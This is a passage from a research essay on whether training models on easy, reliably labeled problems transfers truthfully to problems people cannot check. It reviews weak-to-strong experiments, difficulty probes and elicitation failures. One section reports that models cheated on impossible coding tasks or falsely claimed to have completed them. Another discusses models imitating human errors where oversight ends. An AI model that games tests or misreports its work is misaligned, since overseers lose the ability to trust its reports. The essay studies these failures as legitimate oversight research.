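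The large models learned some of the small supervisor's mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than its accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the large model agrees with it 80% of the time, at least 10 points of that agreement must be on wrong answers. When the difference in size was large, the large model's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

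They also found, more encouragingly, that larger models copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Adding a training term that reinforces a model's own confident answers, even against the labels, reduced copying further. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, this term raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Researchers could apply the same term to unlabeled hard questions in an easy-to-hard experiment, but it would reinforce a confident imitation of human error as readily as a confident correct answer.

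Burns and colleagues warn that imitation may be easier to avoid in their setup than with future models. A future model trained on huge amounts of human text will probably represent human behavior well, while their large models may have had no useful representation of a small model's mistakes. Larger models' tendency to copy less may therefore not hold when a person provides the labels.

### Why exam questions may not separate the two

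The score of a model that imitates people on hard problems depends on whom it imitates. The labels in MATH come from worked solutions by people who could also solve the level 4 and 5 problems, so a model that has learned to predict the answer key will give correct answers at every level.

| Problems | The imitated labeler's answers | Does imitation lower the measured score? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tier | Correct | No |
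| Hard tier, model imitates the answer key | Correct | No |
| Hard tier, model imitates an ordinary person | Often wrong | Yes |
| Real labeling gap | Often wrong | Nobody can measure it |

A model with a perfect score on levels 4 and 5 could still be imitating the answer key, and it could later repeat experts' mistakes. Errors in the key worsen this, because the scoring rewards matching the key on the only problems in the tier where it differs from the truth.

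A more revealing hard tier would contain questions that experts can answer but that most people get wrong in the same way. Experimenters could then count how many of the model's mistakes match the popular one. If a model missed 300 four-option questions and its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, about 100 would match. A count of 200 would suggest imitation, but a question can also mislead a model in the same way it misleads people, without the model imitating them. Experimenters should therefore also count the matches among the zero-shot model's mistakes. If training on easy questions raises the share of mistakes that match, imitation becomes a more likely explanation.

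Another option is to choose labelers whose limits are obvious. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues suggest third-graders. If a model is trained on third-graders' correct answers to easy questions and can tell from the data who gave them, then a model that imitates its labelers should answer harder questions as a third-grader would, while a truthful model should answer them as well as it can.

### Can models tell which problems people find hard?

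Both imitation and the mixed rule require a model to recognize difficult problems. There is good evidence that language models can recognize problems that people find difficult. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of 60 models from before the models began to answer. The problems came from the AMC, an American mathematics competition for school students, and had difficulty ratings based on students' results. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with these ratings. They picked the best layer and position for each model, but with 500 problems, this selection could raise such a high correlation only slightly.

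The correlation was only 0.58 for GSM8K, where the difficulty ratings came from how often language models succeeded. Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for other language models. But the two datasets also contain different kinds of problems, so this comparison alone doesn't establish their conclusion.

A later paper, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), compared both kinds of difficulty on the same AMC problems. It also included baselines that don't use the model's internal activity. One uses only the question's length, and another uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. The table shows the range of rank correlations across two Qwen mathematics models and GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort.

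| Predictor | Difficulty for people | The model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.47 |
| Question length | 0.15 | 0.19 to 0.30 |

Much of what makes an AMC problem hard for people is therefore visible in its vocabulary. A correlation of 0.72 means that the word-count model accounts for about half of the variation in rank (0.72² = 0.52), even though it has no understanding of mathematics. Words like "logarithm" may appear more often in the harder contests. The probe does better than the word-count model, so the activations seem to contain information about difficulty beyond word choice.

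Other studies support this. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that its probe's predictions still correlated with difficulty after controlling for prompt length and topic. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) translated the AMC problems into 21 languages. Probes on early layers transferred between languages substantially better than probes on deep layers, which were more accurate within a single language. A probe that still works after translation can't depend on particular English words, but it could depend on the topic, since a problem about logarithms is still about logarithms in any language.

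As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer and solved more problems, its own success rate became harder to predict from its activations, with the correlation falling from 0.58 to 0.40. Its representation of how hard problems are for humans barely changed. Lugoloobi and Russell also found that larger models represent human difficulty somewhat better, and that reinforcement learning on mathematics strengthened this representation in a small Qwen model. To predict labelers' mistakes, a model would need to know which problems humans find hard, and more capable models probably do.

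Models are much worse at stating how hard a problem is for them. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of graduate economics exam tasks from 1 to 10 without solving them. The models could pick out the hardest tasks, but their other ratings had little relation to how well they did. Asking a model whether a question looks hard is therefore a poor way to find out what it can recognize. The ratings are compatible with the probe results, because the probes also predicted what people find hard better than what the model finds hard.

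Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B writes more reasoning for problems that people find harder, even when it reliably solves them. Its own chance of failure doesn't explain this, which suggests that the model uses information about human difficulty. A probe's success alone wouldn't show that. Working longer on such problems is harmless, and none of these results show a model switching from true answers to human ones, but they do show that a model would have the information it needs to do so.

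### Errors that begin where supervision ends

The most direct test would use a model that is truthful on easy problems and wrong on hard ones because they are hard. The quirky models don't provide this, since the name "Bob" triggers their mistakes at every level of difficulty. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth but gives wrong answers only on problems that people can't supervise, which their datasets don't cover. They left datasets for this case to future work and also suggested experiments in which the prompt has no obvious sign of whether a label is reliable.

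They say that work by Roger and colleagues on "measurement tampering" has a similar aim. A model learns to predict several indirect measurements of an outcome. The methods under test train only on cases where the measurements are accurate, then have to predict the outcome in cases where the measurements are wrong. This resembles the choice between a true answer and a labeler's answer, with the measurements in place of the labeler, except that the cases are split by whether the measurements are accurate instead of by difficulty.

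One could adapt the addition dataset from the quirky models for this purpose. Experimenters would train a model, with no names in the prompts, to judge sums correctly when the smaller number being added is below 100, and to accept sums whose first digit is one too high when that number is 100 or more. They would then train a truth probe on problems where the smaller number is below 100, which the model answers correctly, and test it on the rest.

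This would be a harder test than the original for two reasons. First, the original anomaly detector couldn't rely on difficulty, but here the model gives wrong answers to all hard questions, so a detector that responds only to large numbers would look perfect. To check for false alarms, the experimenters would need a second model trained to be truthful about sums of every size. Second, they would need to show that the first model still represents the correct large sums, for instance with a probe trained on their correct labels. Otherwise, a probe trained on easy sums might fail only because fine-tuning had erased the knowledge.

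Even a clear result would come from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to fail. It would show whether a method works on such a model, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

### Testing for cues

The easiest check is to train a simple baseline classifier on only the length, topic and word counts of the easy questions, and score it on the hard tier. In the example with long "yes" questions, this classifier would score 70%, the same as the supposedly successful method. An even simpler baseline is to always give the more common answer, which Hase and colleagues report scores 53.9% on StrategyQA.

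It makes more sense to report the cue-only accuracy next to the other three scores than to replace the zero-shot score with it as the floor of the SGR. With the cue-only floor, the ceiling in the example would be only 5 points above the floor. A better method that scored 74% would have an SGR of 80%, but with 600 hard questions and independent errors, the standard error of that ratio would be about 50 percentage points.

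A second classifier can use the same features to predict which *tier* a question belongs to. If it succeeds, a language model can probably tell the tiers apart too. A failure is less informative, because a language model may recognize difficulty that a simple classifier misses. On AMC problems, for example, the word-count baseline did worse than the probes.

Matching removes a cue by selecting a set of questions in which the cue doesn't predict the answer. Suppose the example's 600 hard questions include 420 "yes" and 180 "no" questions. Keeping every "no" question and pairing it with a "yes" question of about the same length leaves 360. A model that answers by length alone will then score about 50%. The smaller test raises the standard error of an accuracy near 50% from 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

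Experimenters have to match the tiers separately for each dataset, because Kordi and colleagues found that the link between answer length and difficulty runs in opposite directions in MATH and MMLU-Pro. Matching on length alone can also make the tiers seem better matched than they are. For AMC problems, length correlated at only 0.15 with human difficulty, so two tiers with identical lengths would still differ in most of the ways a model can recognize.

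Matching on topic is more effective but can remove what makes the problems hard. College physics is hard partly because it includes quantum mechanics, so a hard tier restricted to high school topics would no longer represent college physics. Matching also cannot fully hide the tier from a capable model, because a model that can solve a problem can usually recognize that it is hard.

Experimenters should still delete level numbers, subject headings and contest names from the prompts, which is easy to do. A tag such as "Level 5" or "AIME, problem 14" shows the model that a problem is hard. Deleting the tag won't stop a model from recognizing the problem as hard, but it does remove a signal that most unsolved problems would lack.

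Some researchers remove cues from the activations instead. A nearly label-free probe trained on contrast pairs could learn which answer was added, so Mallen and colleagues first erased all linear information about the added answer. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) similarly subtracts the part of the activations that can be predicted linearly from a planning problem's formal features, then trains a probe for difficulty on the rest. Both corrections work only for cues researchers have thought of, and a nonlinear method might still find traces of those cues.

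Training on one dataset and testing on another protects against cues peculiar to one dataset, even those nobody has thought of. If the writers of one test tended to put more detail into "yes" questions, the writers of another may not have. The planning paper applies this idea within its own collection by leaving one type of task out of training at a time and testing the probe on it. It also trains probes on shuffled difficulty ratings, which shows how high they can score when there is nothing to learn.

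Success across datasets is therefore more convincing than success within one. For instance, Hase and colleagues used third-grade ARC examples to improve results on MMLU's college questions, and those gains were unlikely to come from a quirk in how MMLU's questions were written. However, many tests share some cues, such as correct options that are longer than the wrong ones. A poor result on a new dataset doesn't prove that the method relied on a cue, since the subject and style change too. If both datasets have correct answer keys, testing on the new one also can't show whether the method gives true answers or the answers a labeler would give.

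The best way to test a cue is to change it while keeping the answer the same. Experimenters can pad a short question with neutral detail, replace a rare word with a plain one, or label a problem with the wrong difficulty level. If the model's answers change, the cue affects them. This takes fewer questions than comparing two separate groups because each problem is compared with its own altered version. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* similarly adds features such as extra punctuation to randomly chosen solutions.

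Editing a cue can also make the problem itself harder, since extra detail may confuse a model and lower its accuracy. In the economics exam from *Wrong and More Confident*, adding a red herring reduced accuracy most on problems that the models had rated as easy. This may be partly because a model can't do much worse on a problem that it already fails, so the paper also estimates the effect after excluding problems that a model rarely solved.

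Researchers can also edit a model's internal representation of difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model along the difficulty direction their probe had found. A strong shift toward "easy" improved its accuracy on MATH problems and shortened its answers, while shifts toward "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems. The same technique could test whether a model's wrong answers become more human-like when its activations are shifted toward "hard", but side effects would complicate the test. On one example problem, the unmodified model repeated a single word until it ran out of space, and the shift toward "easy" got it to solve the problem. The gain in accuracy may come largely from preventing failures like this.

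Unlike most of these tests, one doesn't need the withheld labels, so a developer could run it even when reliable labels for hard problems are unavailable. Experimenters can take new easy problems with reliable labels and rewrite them to look hard, using advanced vocabulary and a heading from a research journal. If accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, the model treats problems differently when they appear to be beyond what people can check, or the rewriting has made them harder to understand. Asking people to solve both versions would help to separate these explanations. However, a capable model may recognize that the rewritten problems are easy, in which case its accuracy would stay the same regardless of how it behaves on problems that really are hard.

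## How does the hard tier differ from problems nobody can label?

A model trained on easy problems may still do well on the hard tier when the team has dealt with leaks and cues and the tier has plenty of headroom. Hase and colleagues took their own high scores as a sign that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought. This inference applies results from problems with withheld labels to problems that have none, so it holds only if the differences between the two kinds of problem don't matter much.

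| | Hard tier | Real labeling gap |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Experts have settled every problem | Nobody can reliably settle the problems |
| Knowledge | The model has probably read what it needs to know | What it needs may not be in any text |
| Answers | Every question has one | Some questions may have none |
| Composition | Labels are often balanced, and little distracts from the truth | One label may be rare, and other features may stand out more than the truth |
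| Feedback | Failure lowers a visible score | Failure may go unnoticed |

The jump in difficulty from the easy training problems may also be larger for problems nobody can label than for the hard tier. In several experiments, a larger jump alone weakened transfer.

### Only problems that experts could settle

Hase and colleagues needed correct labels to score their models, so they could use only datasets that people had labeled reliably. They list this as a limitation and warn that their results may not extend to problems for which almost no amount of human effort produces accurate labels, such as unsolved scientific questions.

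Dataset creators often make the selection stricter by removing disputed questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on how AI benchmarks depend on human judgment, describes the hardest benchmark questions as ones that experts may dispute and that several qualified people have to discuss before they can defend an answer. These questions also draw on knowledge that experts can't fully write down as rules. If creators keep only questions experts agree on, as they mostly did for GPQA Diamond, they get a cleaner answer key but lose the questions most like problems nobody can label.

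Testing only on hard questions that experts can settle can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a field has 1,000 hard questions and experts can settle 600 of them. If a model answers 70% of those correctly but only 40% of the other 400, its measured accuracy is 70%, but its accuracy on the questions the developer needs it to answer is 40%. Such a gap is plausible because models learn from what experts have written and may be weakest where experts are confused or divided.

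Some labels, though, are missing only because they cost too much. Experts may know an experiment that would settle a question but be unable to run it thousands of times. The answers to such questions aren't necessarily harder for a model to predict than those somebody paid to find, so withholding labels imitates this situation fairly well.

Researchers could look for the effect of selection in a dataset that records each expert's answer. They would compare the share of the headroom that easy labels recover on questions where the experts agreed immediately with the share on questions where they initially disagreed. The disputed questions probably have more wrong labels, so additional experts would have to resolve them before the comparison. If recovery falls as agreement falls, expecting much recovery where experts can't agree at all would be optimistic.

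### Knowledge that is already in the text

Hase and colleagues attribute their results to elicitation, meaning that easy examples draw out abilities the model already has. They explicitly don't conclude that easy examples teach entirely new skills. On this account, easy labels work for college physics because the model was already trained on college physics textbooks.

How much the difference matters depends on why people can't label the problems. A diagnosis may require knowledge from cardiology, oncology and genetics that no single doctor has, although all of it is in print. A model may have read all of it, so elicitation could work much as it does in the experiments. Other problems require an idea that nobody has had yet. Easy labels can't elicit that idea, so the model would have to come up with it.

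The boundary between the hard tier and problems nobody can label is hard to draw in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduces a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. It points out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. So the knowledge needed to solve an open problem may already be written down. A high score on college questions is some evidence about problems whose solutions combine or adapt known ideas, but little evidence about problems that need a new one.

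### A definite answer to every question

Every MATH problem has a final answer, and every MMLU question has one option that counts as correct. Many tasks people would like to delegate to AI systems aren't like this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from *fuzzy* tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, where they may reasonably disagree. People can supervise some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The hardest to supervise are those where human judgment is systematically wrong.

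In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested an extreme case in which some questions have no correct answer. They mixed proposed solutions to GSM8K's arithmetic problems with liberal and conservative political statements, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good judge would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and political statements scores in between.

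They used Llama 3.1 70B with various prompts and probes, including the easy-trained probe that learns only from comparisons between numbers. Some methods ranked the arithmetic solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. To compare their confidence on the two kinds of example, the team calculated how much of the total spread in scores came from the arithmetic:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

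*G* refers to the scores for GSM8K solutions and *P* to those for political statements. Var is the variance, which measures spread, and μ is the average. Relative confidence approaches 100% if all the political statements score close to the average for GSM8K solutions, and is 50% if both sets of scores have the same distribution.

Every method that had no labels for the target task stayed below 60% relative confidence, so the easy-trained probe fails in this way too. If the two averages are equal, a relative confidence of 60% means that the variance of the political scores is two-thirds that of the arithmetic scores. A method at that level scores statements about gun rights almost as confidently as it scores arithmetic.

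The measure also falls when the averages are far apart. A method could do badly just because it scores all political statements differently from all arithmetic, even if none of its individual scores is decisive. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that some methods separated the examples by source dataset. A more realistic test would use unanswerable questions that look like answerable ones, such as word problems missing a necessary number.

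To set an upper bound for comparison, the team also trained a probe with labels for both kinds of example, giving the political statements a target halfway between true and false. This probe did well, so the model's activations contained enough information for the task. However, it may have relied partly on recognizing the topic, which would help less with questions that can't be told apart by subject.

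Models that write answers also have trouble with impossible tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites tests that used impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. An experiment with only solvable problems would not reveal this behavior. Experimenters could add some impossible problems to the hard tier, let the model decline to answer, and report separately how often it declines solvable and impossible problems.

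### Rare labels and distracting features

An easy-trained probe doesn't learn from the target examples, so it avoids the trouble that rare labels cause for label-free methods such as CCS. But rarity still affects how useful the probe is. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on malicious command sequences, which might mean catching about 80% of them while also flagging 20% of the harmless ones. If half of all sequences are malicious, 80% of its alarms are correct. If only one in a hundred is malicious, about 4% are correct, although the AUROC is the same.

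The 0.87 may also come partly from a cue in the data. A weaker language model wrote at least one command in 58% of the harmless sequences, but none in the malicious ones. A detector that recognized only the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of 0.79 (0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5). The probe did better than that, so this cue can't explain the whole result.

Canavan and colleagues also tested what happens when something other than the truth stands out. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem, and the methods had to identify the correct one. They then added a feature to one solution, chosen at random, to make it stand out, so the feature carried no information about which solution was correct.

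In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor gave the same answer as the chosen solution. This tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with someone's stated view, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In another version, the chosen solution had extra punctuation, such as exclamation points, and most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. When the team changed the solution's tense, most stayed within 2 points.

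The paper reports that strongly distracting features lowered the accuracy of all its methods, including the easy-trained probe. The professor is a slightly unfair distraction, though. Outside the experiment, a professor's answer to an arithmetic problem is good evidence, and a judge can reasonably give it some weight. The experimenters knew that this professor was right only half the time, but the model didn't have that information.

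In two further datasets, the easy-trained probe follows the wrong feature. One contains claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about whether a claim was factually correct, the predictions of nearly all methods matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were ensembles of many probes built from the main directions of variation in the activations.

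The other dataset contains comments from news sites. The prompt was to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, but nearly every method's answers matched the labels for toxicity about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. The exception was a prompting method that repeatedly labels its own examples. The probe trained on easy examples failed on both datasets.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods follow whichever feature is most salient to the model. Another possible explanation for the PolitiFact result is that an 8-billion-parameter model lacks the information to classify many of the claims as true or false, but that doesn't explain the GSM8K result, where accuracy fell although the problems stayed the same.

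The easy-trained probe's failures may come partly from its training data. Comparisons between two numbers have no political leaning, so their labels did not train the probe to ignore politics. Training on easy problems that contain the distraction might work better, such as simple sums shown with the answer of a professor who is right half the time. This would help only with distractions that developers know about, and in a real gap they may not know which features are most salient to the model.

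These results cover only part of what researchers mean by easy training. Canavan and colleagues call their methods representative but not exhaustive, and didn't include fine-tuning on labels or weak-to-strong methods. The main easy-trained method was one linear probe, trained on a task very different from the target tasks, and none of the methods let the model reason before judging. A reward model trained on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, for example, might do better. The team also mentions possible remedies it didn't try, such as using rough predicted labels to rebalance the training data.

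Researchers tried combining easy labels with label-free training. In one version, they trained a probe on both at once. In another, they trained an ensemble of probes and gave more weight to those that did well on the easy task. These combinations sometimes helped, but none solved the problems reliably.

### Failures that nobody notices

In an experiment, a bad method gets a low score and the researchers try another one. As an example of a method that can't be scored, Canavan and colleagues describe one meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If it misses these cases, nobody has labels that would reveal the failure, which may stay hidden until it causes a catastrophe.

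A developer can look for warning signs without labels, for instance by checking whether several judges agree. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions. When all three agree, they are right 98.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Judges built from the same model and trained on the same easy labels are probably closer to the second case. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a similar warning about AI-generated research, where shared weights, training data and methods can make ten papers look like much stronger evidence than they are.

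Hidden errors are sometimes discovered later. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. If a model wrongly predicts that a material will be strong, someone will find out by making the material. The institute's researchers worry about errors in AI safety because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

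They also explain why training on an easier task doesn't avoid the need for evaluation. They call the easier task a *training proxy* and the intended one the *true task*. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests miss some forms of dishonesty, a model could predict the results perfectly without learning anything about those forms. The researchers conclude that the proxy is no better than the evaluations it is based on.

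An easy-to-hard experiment uses the easy tier as a proxy for training and the hard tier to test whether that proxy works. A high score on levels 4 and 5 of MATH is good evidence that training on levels 1 to 3 helps with competition problems. It supports using the same training for open problems only if levels 4 and 5 are a good substitute for them. Checking that directly would require answers to the open problems.

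The institute's researchers suggest getting better at judging the true task, and also trying to understand generalization well enough to predict when training on a proxy will transfer. Easy-to-hard experiments can help with the second by showing which differences between training and test weaken transfer, if the experimenters vary those differences separately.

### What the experiment can rule out

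Every question in the hard tier has an answer, and textbooks cover the subject. Problems nobody can label may lack these advantages, so if a method fails on the hard tier, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on them. The experiment is therefore useful for rejecting methods before anyone depends on them.

GSM8K has an answer key, which Canavan and colleagues also withheld and used only for scoring. They removed some of the usual advantages by adding distractions, making one label rare or mixing in unanswerable questions. They recommend that future evaluations include the difficulties of the most important intended uses, so evaluators would not have to choose between a convenient benchmark and no test at all.

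A failure can still be misleading if the experiment has no headroom or the model is too weak. For example, a researcher who tested the easy-trained probe on malicious commands with only the smaller Llama model might have given up on a method that did much better with the larger one.

Defenders of the experiment can also reply that experts are often the best available source of correct answers. Researchers have found two partial alternatives, which are to ask experts for less than a full answer or to use unsolved problems and check the solutions later.

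### Experts who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments. They call a judgment that an option is wrong a *complementary label*.

Each question has *K* options, each with its own specialist. For every question, the experimenters pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" gives a complementary one.

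To estimate accuracy, they take the questions with complementary labels and count how often the model avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. A correct model always avoids it. A wrong model has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and because the specialist was picked at random, the chance that it is the one ruled out is 1/(*K* − 1). If *A* is the model's accuracy and *q* is the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option, then

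q = 1 − (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Solving for *A* gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If a model avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Nobody has to identify the correct options to calculate this estimate.

Complementary labels are noisier than ordinary ones, so experimenters need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many for the same precision, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. That is about four times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

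When Yin and colleagues tested complementary labels on GPQA, 120 of them gave an average estimate of 59.2%, close to the 59.5% measured with all the ordinary labels, but the typical error of a single estimate was 9.4 points. When they classified Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, a small dataset gave an estimate of 19.4% with ordinary labels and 10.8% with complementary ones, and the typical error of the second estimate was 16.5 points. Their results were steadier when they combined many complementary labels with a few ordinary ones.

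Noise of this size makes easy-to-hard generalization hard to measure. With 600 four-option questions and an accuracy near 50%, complementary labels raise the standard error of the accuracy from 2.0 to 4.6 points. For an SGR of 80% with 10 points of headroom, the standard error of the SGR would rise from 26 to about 59 percentage points, if the errors are independent. Researchers could use complementary labels to tell whether a model's accuracy is 50% or 80%, but rarely to tell whether easy labels work as well as hard ones.

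The estimate also depends on picking the specialist at random. If experts instead rule out whichever option is most obviously wrong, the model will probably avoid that option too. In the example with four options and a true accuracy of 70%, its wrong answers might match the ruled-out option a sixth of the time instead of a third. It would then avoid the ruled-out option 95% of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 85%.

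The design also assumes more expertise than it first seems to, because it fits only questions that a full panel of specialists could answer, even if no single expert could. If each specialist can reliably confirm or reject a different option, asking all of them reveals the answer. The method no longer applies if none of them can recognize the correct answer, or if there are wrong options that none of them can judge.

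So far, Yin and colleagues have tested the method only on questions with known answers, generating the experts' responses from the answer key. They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for good ways to combine language-model calls. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, on a multiple-choice version of MATH and on medical abstracts. They used whichever estimates performed better, corrected or uncorrected, so the comparison may slightly favor their systems. The method also needs multiple-choice questions, and they accept that neither kind of label is reliable when the truth is unclear.

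### Problems that someone solves later

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and about half are still unsolved. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website that lists them, built a benchmark with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI. For it, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that no expert had settled as of August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. No complete solution to any of them existed in print for a model to memorize.

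A computer can check the solutions because the models must write them in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. A model succeeds if it proves the conjecture or its negation, and an independent program confirms that the proof is valid and proves exactly the right statement. People have to understand the question well enough to state it in Lean, but they don't need to know the answer.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and different setups raised Astra's total to five and cost more than $220,000. According to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI systems and mathematicians had together solved 17 conjectures by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over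 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

This shows that AI systems can solve some problems for which no one had an answer key. But Astra's training presumably included many hard problems with known answers, so it doesn't show that labels on easy problems are enough to train a system to do this. To test that, experimenters would need a model whose training labels they control.

Open problems also can't replace the hard tier completely. Without hard labels to train on, researchers can't measure a ceiling, so they can't calculate SGR. The floor is so close to zero for most models that an improvement might be one or two problems. Failures are also ambiguous, because a model may have a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly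 because the standard library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

Requiring checkable answers also limits which problems can be included. The statement has to be expressible in Lean, which excludes much of mathematics and nearly everything outside it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another Epoch collection, which includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify directly, such as a graph with certain properties. Most open problems require a general proof instead, and Adamczewski and Bloom report an estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems in that collection have no solution of the required kind.

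The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom also describe, is closer to an ordinary hard tier. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but never published, so the answers exist but are kept out of the models' training text. For 7 of the 10 problems in the second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade. The design is hard to scale because marking the 39 submissions took 30 expert referees. It also covers only problems that experts could solve.

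A simpler test would be to ask a frozen model only whether each Erdős conjecture is true, and use later proofs as the labels. When Epoch AI last updated its page, all 17 solutions were more recent than the published training cutoff of any model it had evaluated, so none of those models could have been trained on them. With only 17 labels, though, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of 12 percentage points.

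Such a test could distinguish models that predict the truth from models that repeat what experts believe, which an ordinary answer key can't do. Two of the five conjectures that Astra settled turned out differently than mathematicians had expected. Astra found a counterexample to a conjecture about sets of numbers that Erdős made in 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem. It also disproved a conjecture by Erdős and two colleagues, who suspected that a certain kind of graph always exists. A model that had learned to give experts' answers would probably have got both wrong.

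Waiting for solutions doesn't entirely remove the selection problem. The first conjectures to be solved are probably the ones closest to known methods, and the remaining 51 still can't be scored. Since AI systems found many of the solutions, the scored conjectures may also overrepresent the kinds of problem they can handle.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute propose a broader version of the same test, using research projects completed after a model's training data ends. These include judgments that no proof checker could assess, such as which explanation of an experiment will hold up. One could train an older model on easy judgments, ask it about research that was unfinished at the time, and compare its answers with what scientists later found. An older model leaves more finished research to test it on. The institute's researchers suggest using such projects to compare training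 proxies, which would show whether a proxy that works well on textbook questions also works on questions that were still open when the model's training data ended.
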